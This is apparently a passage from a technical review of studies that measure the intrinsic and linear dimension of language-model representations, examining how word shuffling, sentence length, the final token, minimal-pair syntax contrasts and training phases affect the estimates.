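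The difference between coupling levels is more informative. At the start of training, the intrinsic dimension was higher for k = 1 than for k = 4 in both shuffled and coherent text. Around step 1,000, this difference became small for shuffled text but settled at about 25 for coherent text. The linear dimension showed no such change. Only the models' parameters differed between checkpoints, so training must have caused the results for shuffled and coherent text to diverge. A plausible explanation is that an untrained network mostly mixes a sentence's word vectors regardless of their order, and that training makes order matter.

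### Longer and shorter sentences

Lee and colleagues repeated the measurements with sentences of 5, 8, 11 and 15 words. Both dimensions rose with length and levelled off at around 11 words. Reducing coupling raised both dimensions at every length where the researchers tried this. The gap in intrinsic dimension between coherent and shuffled text also grew with length, from almost nothing at five words.

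The result for five-word sentences fits the view that the gap depends on meaning. The template produces sentences such as "The nurse grooms the dog", with one job, one action and one animal. These three words suggest the same event in almost any order, so shuffling removes little meaning. Shuffling a 17-word sentence with two people and an animal makes it hard to tell which adjectives describe whom and who did what.

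But longer sentences also have many more possible orders, nearly all of them ungrammatical, so a long shuffled sentence is probably more unlike ordinary text than a short shuffled one. The gap could therefore grow with length even if intrinsic dimension had nothing specifically to do with meaning.

### Shuffled natural text

Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect of shuffling in text that was not built from a template. They took sequences of 20 words and punctuation marks from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, and ran them through five models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. In ordinary text, the intrinsic dimension rose to a peak in the early or middle layers. The peak typically began at layer 6 or 7 of 32 and ended by layer 20, although in one model, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. In shuffled text, the intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer.

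Their shuffle destroyed more structure than Lee and colleagues' did, because they randomised the order of the whole corpus before cutting it into sequences. Each shuffled sequence therefore mixes words from unrelated texts, and its low dimension could reflect the loss of a common topic as well as the loss of word order. They also chose the neighbourhood size separately for ordinary and shuffled text. For Llama on the book corpus, the sizes were 32 and 128, respectively. The estimates changed little when they halved or doubled the size, but these two sizes differ by a factor of four.

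Other measurements support the view that the peak involves abstract processing. Cheng and colleagues trained probes on each layer and found that, in the layers of the peak, probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length or whether it contained a particular word. Probes that detected swapped words, an out-of-place word or clauses in the wrong order were at or near their best accuracy in these layers. The peak also tended to begin earlier in models that predicted the text better (correlation between surprisal and onset 0.65, p = 0.01). These are correlations across layers and models, and Cheng and colleagues leave the causal question to future work.

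The peak was missing in untrained models and grew as Pythia trained. This growth could be consistent with the early fall that Lee and colleagues observed, because much of the fall may have happened by step 512, the earliest partly trained checkpoint for which Cheng and colleagues list their settings. Cheng and colleagues would then have seen only the later growth.

### Phases of representation geometry

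Linear measures change in stages too. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed OLMo and Pythia models through training on natural text. Their main measure is the effective rank of the last-token representations:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variance along axis i. If n axes share the variance equally, the effective rank is n. If each axis has half the variance of the one before, the effective rank is 4, the participation ratio is 3, and the 99 per cent cutoff gives 7 axes.

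Li and colleagues found three phases of training. The effective rank first collapsed while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, was still increasing. It then grew two- to threefold, as the models' predictions moved closer to the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. In the third phase, the variance became more concentrated along the leading axes. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came in this phase, while scores on SciQ, a science test, rose in both the second and third phases.

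The initial collapse may be the same event as the fall that Lee and colleagues found before step 1,000. If so, the learning-rate schedule might help explain its timing. Li and colleagues also reproduced all three phases in a small linear model that sorts inputs into classes. The phases required only unequal class frequencies and fewer dimensions than classes. This model processes no sentences, so a transition of this kind can occur without any learning about meaning. That weakens the case for inferring linguistic understanding from the timing of Lee and colleagues' transition, though Li and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

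Training after pretraining changes the geometry again. In a series of models based on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on instructions and on human preferences raised the effective rank, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it. Lee and colleagues tested only models without this further training, so their measurements may not apply to the chat models that most people use.

### The reading in terms of meaning and form

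Lee and colleagues propose that intrinsic dimension reflects meaning and linear dimension reflects form, by which they mean the variety of word sequences, whether or not they make sense. Shuffling adds to this variety and destroys sentence meaning, which would explain why it moves the two measures in opposite directions.

The theory behind this draws on 2021 work by Stefano Recanatesi and colleagues. A system that predicts its inputs has to represent a wide range of them, which pushes the linear dimension up. It also has to find the few hidden variables that matter for prediction, which pushes the intrinsic dimension down. The argument explains how representations can have thousands of linear dimensions but only tens of intrinsic ones. It is less helpful for comparing coherent and shuffled text, because a low intrinsic dimension could mean either that a model has summarised its inputs efficiently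 or that it has extracted very little from them.

Varying the coupling can't separate meaning from form in coherent text, because a corpus with fewer ties has more varied sentences and more varied meanings. Both dimensions rise, as they would on either account. The case for separating meaning from form therefore depends almost entirely on shuffling. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, describe the earlier study's variable more cautiously as n-gram diversity, the variety of short word sequences. Emily Cheng is an author of both papers.

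Li and colleagues' results weaken the case for linking the linear dimension only to form. When they kept just the ten leading axes of Pythia-1B's representations, accuracy on SciQ fell from 84 to 23 per cent, about the level of guessing. Removing only those ten axes had almost no effect. The many low-variance axes, which a linear count includes when the cutoff is high, evidently carry information the model needs to answer questions about content. Domenichelli and colleagues also grouped token representations by surface and syntactic properties and found that the groups differed in both linear and nonlinear dimension.

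*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) points out that different dimension measures describe different properties and needn't agree. A contrast between TwoNN and PCA can therefore be read as a contrast between meaning and form only if other evidence ties one measure to meaning and the other to form.

### The correlation with compressed size

Lee and colleagues estimated each corpus's surface complexity by its size after gzip compression and compared this with the linear and intrinsic dimensions. The correlation with the linear dimension was between 0.86 and 1.0 for seven of the nine models. The correlation with the intrinsic dimension ranged from −0.36 to 0.05 and was not significant for any model. They conclude that, of the two, only the linear dimension reflects surface complexity.

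A correlation near zero can also result from two strong trends that cancel out. Lee and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of corpora, and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of corpus i. Suppose that all four shuffled corpora compress to larger files than all four coherent ones. The following hypothetical ranking, from 1 for the lowest to 8 for the highest, agrees with every trend in the first table of this section:

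| Corpus | Rank by file size | Rank by intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent, k = 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Coherent, k = 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Coherent, k = 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Coherent, k = 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Shuffled, k = 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Shuffled, k = 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Shuffled, k = 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Shuffled, k = 1 | 8 | 6 |

The two rankings agree perfectly within the coherent corpora and within the shuffled ones. But across all eight corpora, the squared rank differences add up to 80, so the correlation is 1 − 480/504 ≈ 0.05. If every coherent corpus had a higher intrinsic dimension than every shuffled one, each rank difference would be 4 and the correlation would be −0.52, still with perfect agreement within each group.

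This objection is again an inference, not a published criticism, but it follows directly from the results. Lee and colleagues found that less coupling raises the intrinsic dimension in both kinds of text. It also makes the files larger, so within each kind of text, intrinsic dimension rises with surface complexity. The near-zero figure shows only that shuffling reverses this relationship, which was already clear from the main comparison.

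The figure is also unstable. An appendix to the paper gives different values for the same 17-word sentences, such as 0.48 instead of 0.01 for Pythia-6.9B. With eight corpora, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that there is no correlation. When Lee and colleagues combined sentences of all lengths, the correlation with intrinsic dimension rose to between 0.5 and 0.6, presumably because longer sentences increase both quantities.

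### The last word of the sentence

Another problem is that Lee and colleagues measured the last token of each sentence. A coherent 17-word sentence always ends with a noun from the second list of jobs, but a shuffled one can end with any of its words. This difference follows from the design of the template, and they don't discuss it.

In a coherent sample, each of 50 nouns ends about 200 sentences. In a shuffled sample, about 6 per cent of sentences end with one of those nouns, and about 24 per cent end with "the" or "then". The rest end with one of about 600 other words, each of which ends about 12 sentences.

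The last token's vector begins as the vector of the last word, and each layer only adds to it, so sentences with the same last word may lie close together. A greater variety of last words would spread the vectors in more directions and raise the linear dimension. Fewer sentences would also share each last word, leaving the points around it sparser, and estimators tend to underestimate the intrinsic dimension more when points are sparse. Measuring at the last token could therefore shift both measures in the directions that Lee and colleagues observed, even if meaning had no effect.

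Two of the paper's results partly address the concern about last words. First, the coupling gap in shuffled text shrank only around step 1,000, although the mix of last words is the same at every checkpoint. However, training may also change how strongly the last word influences the vector. Second, coherent and shuffled five-word sentences have nearly equal intrinsic dimensions, although only the coherent ones always end with an animal. But the shuffled sentences there have only about three times as many possible last words as the coherent ones, compared with about 13 times as many in the 17-word template. An effect of the last word would also grow with sentence length.

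Natural text provides better evidence on this point. Cheng and colleagues cut their sequences at arbitrary points, so ordinary and shuffled sequences end with similar words, and shuffling still lowered the intrinsic dimension. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test that also shuffled only within sequences. They took 20 tokens from the middle of each of 2,244 texts, shuffled them, and compared the last-token representations in Llama. The intrinsic dimension again peaked higher for the unshuffled sequences.

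The last word is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall in intrinsic dimension. This is less certain for the rise in linear dimension, which neither of these studies measured. Lee and colleagues' results for the Pile fit both explanations. Linear dimension grew by 0.81 per coordinate of model width on these excerpts, compared with about 0.62 on shuffled template sentences. The excerpts have a far larger vocabulary than the template, but they presumably also end with a greater variety of words.

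### Meaningless or merely unfamiliar

Shuffled sentences are unfamiliar to the models as well as meaningless. Lee and colleagues suggest that this unfamiliarity may be why the models can't combine the words into a meaning. A simpler possibility is that models respond similarly to any text they can't predict. A last-token representation has to help predict the next token, and a shuffled sentence may provide little basis for a prediction. Representations of different shuffled sentences might then vary in fewer ways.

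Comparing checkpoints doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. An untrained model has seen no text, so coherent and shuffled sentences are equally unfamiliar to it, and only coherent text becomes familiar as training proceeds. Both explanations therefore predict that the two kinds of text will separate early in training. Both also predict a larger gap for longer sentences. The agreement between TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator is evidence that the difference exists, but it doesn't identify the cause.

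### When shuffling raises intrinsic dimension

Shuffling has the opposite effect when the points are the tokens of a single text. In their main experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues cut 2,244 texts from the Pile to 1,024 tokens each and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each text's tokens at every layer. They then split the texts into blocks and shuffled the blocks. Intrinsic dimension reached a higher peak when the blocks were smaller, and the highest when they shuffled single tokens. They replicated the effect with three estimators.

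The intrinsic dimension was also higher for texts that the model predicted less well, as measured by average surprisal. The correlation was about 0.7 for OPT. Another experiment kept the word order but replaced between 10 and 100 per cent of the words with random ones. The intrinsic dimension rose as more words were replaced, typically levelling off at around half. Incoherent content can therefore have the same effect as disrupted word order. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that shuffling prompts also raised the middle-layer peak in the emergence of long-lived topological features, which are aspects of a point cloud's shape that persist across layers.

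These findings don't contradict Lee and colleagues, since the tokens of one text and the last tokens of many texts form different clouds. But they do show that more meaning doesn't always produce a higher intrinsic dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues' explanation of the reversal is not fully convincing. They argue that tokens within a coherent text have a lower dimension because they share meaning, but that the last tokens of shuffled sequences have a lower dimension because they share less meaning. Shared meaning would then have to lower the dimension in one case and raise it in the other, and they give no detailed mechanism for this difference.

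### Controls still missing

Several further experiments could distinguish between the remaining explanations. The table gives the expected result of each experiment if the intrinsic dimension of last-token representations depends on sentence meaning.

| Experiment | Explanation it would test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the first 16 words and leave the last noun in place | Variety of last words | The intrinsic dimension still falls |
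| Add the same word to the end of every sentence and measure there | Variety of last words | The gap between coherent and shuffled text remains |
| Replace words with random ones of the same part of speech | Loss of grammar rather than meaning | The intrinsic dimension falls although the grammar is intact |
| Continue training on shuffled sentences, then measure new ones | Unfamiliar text | The intrinsic dimension stays low |
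| Remove repeated sentences before measuring | Duplicates at k = 4 | The coherent gap between k = 1 and k = 4 stays near 25 |

Most of these require only new input sentences or a new calculation. Continued training takes more computation, and its results are harder to interpret because it changes the model as well as the familiarity of the text. The model might also learn to recover meaning from shuffled words, and then either explanation could account for a rise in intrinsic dimension. Researchers would therefore need to test whether the model can identify who did what in a shuffled sentence.

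## Finer contrasts than shuffling

Shuffling a sentence breaks its grammar, removes much of its meaning and makes it unlike most of a model's training text. It can also change the last word, where many researchers take their measurements. Any of these changes could explain a measured difference between ordinary and shuffled text. Some researchers have therefore tried smaller changes, such as replacing one conjunction with another. Others have left the text unchanged and looked for properties that accompany a high intrinsic dimension.

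### How the last word affects the estimate

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, measured how the variety of last words affects intrinsic dimension. They built eleven sets of 10,000 Wikipedia excerpts, each cut off at a noun. In one set every excerpt ended in the same noun, in another each ended in a different noun, and the rest fell in between. They ran the excerpts through eight models and estimated the dimension from neighbourhoods of 16 to 512 points.

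Excerpts with the same last word tended to lie close together. A small neighbourhood therefore contains mostly one word, and the estimate describes how that word's representation varies with its context. A larger neighbourhood takes in other words, so the estimate describes the variety of the vocabulary. The switch begins when

number of different last words = number of excerpts / number of neighbours

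With 10,000 excerpts and 128 neighbours, the dimension fell as the number of different last words increased to about 78, then rose as more were added. The effect was strong enough to reverse the order of nouns and prepositions. Nouns had a higher dimension in ordinary text, but prepositions had a higher one when Osman and colleagues used 25 words from each class, matched for frequency.

This strengthens the concern about Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which coherent sentences had far fewer different last words than shuffled ones. TwoNN uses only each sentence's two nearest neighbours, most of which probably have the same last word as that sentence. In that case, having fewer different last words would raise the coherent text's dimension even if meaning had no effect. However, Osman and colleagues didn't test such small neighbourhoods, and shuffling also lowers the dimension of natural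 text when the last words are similar.

### Sentences that differ in one respect

Baroni and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in as little as possible apart from the property of interest. They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen) and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last-token representations with TwoNN. They compared three kinds of pair:

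| Contrast | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination and subordination | The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting … | The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting … |
| Right-branching and centre-embedding | The politicians advised the potters that were waiting | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting |
| Clear and ambiguous attachment | The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold | The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold |

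The full sentences for coordination and subordination have four clauses. "And" puts the clauses side by side, while "that" nests each clause inside the one before. In centre-embedding, a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. This makes the sentence harder for people to process but hardly changes its meaning. In the ambiguous sentence, either the friend or the mother could have given birth.

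The two versions of a coordination or centre-embedding pair contain the same words apart from the conjunctions, and they end with the same word, always a participle such as "waiting". Both corpora in a comparison have the same number of independent choices. Vocabulary, sentence length, the last word and the number of choices therefore can't explain a difference in dimension between the corpora. The ambiguity pairs are less closely matched, because one or both of the nouns before the relative clause change.

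In all three contrasts, the more complex sentences tended to have a higher dimension, but in different layers. As a reference point, Baroni and colleagues used the middle-layer peak that they found for ordinary Wikipedia text:

- **Subordination** had nearly the same dimension as coordination in the early layers. The two usually separated at the peak or just before it, and subordination then stayed higher. In Qwen they separated much earlier.
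- **Centre-embedding** had a higher dimension than right-branching mainly before the peak. After it, the difference disappeared, and in four of the six models it reversed.
- **Ambiguous sentences** had a slightly higher dimension through most of the network, with no clear link to the peak.

### The reversal and the position of the last token

Baroni and colleagues suggest that the reversal for centre-embedding comes from measuring at the last token. In "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", the last word is inside the relative clause. In the centre-embedded version, the relative clause has already ended and "waiting" belongs to the main clause. The last word is therefore the same in both sentences, but its grammatical position differs. If being inside a nested clause raises the dimension in later layers, as the subordination results suggest, right-branching sentences would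 have the higher dimension there.

They checked this with sentences such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", which also contain a relative clause but don't end inside it. These had a lower dimension than the centre-embedded sentences throughout the network, with no reversal after the peak. This fits the explanation, but they end with a noun instead of a participle, so the comparison again has the problem of different last words.

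Subordinate sentences may have a higher dimension because of nesting itself or because of the word "that". The difference between subordination and coordination was clear in all six models with four clauses, weaker with three, and slight or absent with two, but each extra clause adds both a level of nesting and another "that". The choice of conjunction can matter even without nesting, since replacing "and" with "or" raised the dimension in every model except Pythia, though not to the level of subordination. Baroni and colleagues suggest that "or" makes the meaning more complex by introducing alternatives. A further test could use sentences that repeat "that" without nesting the clauses more deeply, such as "The nurse is saying that the tutor is writing and that the banker is listening".

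The complex sentences were also less predictable in every model. For Pythia, the average surprisal (negative log probability) was 5.14 nats per token for subordination and 4.77 for coordination. Verbs such as "babbling" rarely introduce a clause with "that", so the two versions still differ in familiarity. But the less predictable sentences have the higher dimension here, whereas shuffling lowers it, so a rule that unpredictable text lowers the dimension can't explain both results.

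### Comparing neighbours and removing layers

Two corpora can have the same dimension and still be organised differently. Baroni and colleagues therefore also checked whether sentences that are neighbours in one version remain neighbours in the other. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each sentence's nearest neighbour in version A and finds where that neighbour ranks by distance in version B:

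Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

With N = 10,000 sentences, an average rank of 500 gives an imbalance of 0.1. Unrelated arrangements give an average rank of about 5,000 and an imbalance of about 1. As a check, Baroni and colleagues compared active sentences with their own passive versions and got values near 0. Comparing them with the passive versions of other sentences gave values near 1.

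Coordinate and subordinate sentences had very similar neighbours, with values mostly below 0.1. From about the start of the peak, however, the subordinate version predicted neighbours in the coordinate version better than the reverse in five of the six models. Baroni and colleagues explain this by saying that subordinate sentences contain roughly the same information plus a link between the clauses, because they specify what the blacksmith is babbling. This is only approximately true, since "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting" doesn't assert that the politicians are doubting. Centre-embedded and right-branching sentences showed no such asymmetry, which fits their nearly identical meanings.

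The researchers also removed each layer in turn and recorded how often the model still predicted the same next token. Removing a layer tended to change more predictions for subordinate sentences than for coordinate ones. In four models, removing layers around the peak had an especially large effect on subordinate sentences. In Qwen, this happened just after the peak, while in Gemma, removing a late layer of the peak affected coordinate sentences more. The other two contrasts showed no clear difference.

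This intervention shows that the removed layers affect the output, but not that the higher dimension does. Removing a layer removes everything it computes, and the model may also have been less certain of the next token after a subordinate sentence, which would make its prediction easier to change. The centre-embedding results show that dimension can differ without a matching difference in how much the output depends on a layer. Baroni and colleagues say the mechanism linking dimension to linguistic complexity is still unknown.

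### Predicting the dimension around each excerpt

Domenichelli and colleagues studied many properties together in natural text, whereas minimal pairs test one property at a time in artificial sentences. They estimated the dimension around each of 2,000 excerpts from the Pile in Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B. They then tried to predict it from 46 features, 43 describing the text's length, parts of speech and grammatical structure, and three describing how common its tokens were. The excerpts ended at punctuation, so differences between final content words should matter less than in the template sentences.

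They measured success by R² on excerpts that the predictor had not seen in training:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A worse predictor has a negative score. R² was between 0.25 and 0.27 in the early layers, rose to between 0.44 and 0.55 in the middle, and was between 0.26 and 0.43 in the late layers. The table compares the middle-layer results with several controls:

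| Information given to the predictor | Pythia | Qwen | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 features | 0.505 | 0.547 | 0.439 |
| Without the three frequency features | 0.504 | 0.547 | 0.439 |
| Without the four features for text, sentence and word length | 0.476 | 0.527 | 0.416 |
| 46 common words instead of the features | 0.274 | 0.323 | 0.258 |
| Perplexity alone | −0.077 | 0.006 | −0.075 |

The frequency features were clearly unnecessary for these predictions, but the perplexity control is less convincing. In Qwen's middle layer, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.49 with dimension, so it must carry some useful information. The predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. These trees could divide the excerpts into groups as small as two, so with only one feature they probably fitted a lot of noise. A simpler predictor might have done better. One that captured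 the rank correlation would explain about 0.49² = 24 per cent of the variance in rank, which is less than half of what the full set of features achieved but well above zero.

In the middle layers, excerpts with a high proportion of common nouns and long words tended to have a lower dimension, while those with more pronouns and explicit subjects tended to have a higher one. For Pythia, the estimated dimension was about 51 for an excerpt on measuring acids in mammalian cells and 199 for "In other news: I've re-discovered my love for Bismuth." Domenichelli and colleagues describe the low-dimensional excerpts as more technical and the high-dimensional ones as more informal or narrative.

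Genre could therefore explain much of the result. Technical abstracts may form tight groups in a model's representations because they share a subject and a style, and their many nouns may only identify the genre. Consistent with this, R² in Qwen's middle layer rose from 0.17 with 10 neighbours to 0.61 with 3,000, a fifth of the reference set. Larger neighbourhoods give steadier estimates, but one this large might also cover much of a genre. R² also depended on the estimator, and was only 0.24 to 0.27 in the middle layers with maximum likelihood.

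Measures of syntactic depth were not among the features that regularly contributed most to the predictions, which is somewhat surprising given the results for subordination. Deep nesting may be too rare in short natural excerpts to have much influence, or other features, such as length, may already carry the same information. Domenichelli and colleagues found correlations in existing text, which don't show that adding a pronoun or removing a noun would change the dimension.

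### Scrambling compared with paraphrase

Another approach measures how changing a text affects the agreement between different models. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, from BERT to Mistral-7B. They represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors rather than relying on the last token's vector. They measured the distance between every pair of sentences in each model and calculated the rank correlation between two models' distances. When the correlation is high, sentences that are close together in one model tend to be close together in the other.

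In one experiment, Wu and Khosla gave one model 750 intact sentences and varied the input to a second. The correlation was 0.47 when the second model also received the intact sentences, 0.44 with paraphrases, 0.22 with scrambled sentences, and 0.21 with only the content words in random order. Paraphrasing, which changes many words but keeps the meaning, lowered the correlation far less than scrambling, which keeps the words but destroys the structure. The models' agreement therefore can't depend only on which words are present. But paraphrases are still ordinary English and scrambled sentences aren't, so this comparison doesn't separate the loss of structure from unfamiliarity. The scrambled sentences also lacked punctuation.

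In the first layer, scrambled sentences produced nearly as much agreement as intact ones and more than paraphrases did. In later layers, paraphrases produced more agreement than scrambled sentences. Early representations evidently depend more on words than on their order.

Much of the drop may also come from giving the models different inputs. When Wu and Khosla gave both models the same input, the correlation was 0.38 for word lists, 0.34 for sentences with invented content words, and 0.31 for lists of invented words. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.21 or 0.22, which come from other sentences, but they indicate that models' representations can be considerably correlated even for text without grammar or familiar words. Scrambling one model's input mainly shows how far its representations move from those of the original sentences.

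Exchanging the people in "The president advised the doctor" or reversing the order of two sentences barely reduced agreement, but changing a negation, for example by replacing "nobody" with "a person", reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18. The large effect of scrambling therefore need not come from losing track of who did what to whom. Averaging all the token vectors may also hide such an exchange, since both versions contain the same words. Wu and Khosla acknowledge that their changes may alter several properties at once, so the results don't identify a unique cause.

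### Attention on shuffled text

Different models can also give similar relative amounts of attention to the tokens in a document. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) calculated how much attention each token receives on average across a model's heads and positions, giving more weight to attention that contributed more to the model's vectors. They then removed the effect of a token's position in the text and compared the results for 67 models. Each model's pattern had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the combined pattern of the other models for the same document, but only about 0.02 for a different document.

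In a smaller test without the weighting, the corresponding agreement among models with Pythia's tokenizer was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. The limit of 2,048 tokens covered fewer characters when the text was scrambled, so the texts differed in length. Maiorca and colleagues consider the finding that real text ranks above shuffled words reliable, but treat the size of the further drop for random tokens as provisional.

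Shuffling therefore weakens the shared attention pattern but leaves most of it in place. The part that disappears may not be syntactic, since Maiorca and colleagues found no strong match between the shared pattern and conventional syntactic structure. Models that made more similar next-token predictions also had more similar attention patterns. If shuffled text makes their predictions diverge, their attention could diverge too, whether or not they represent phrases.
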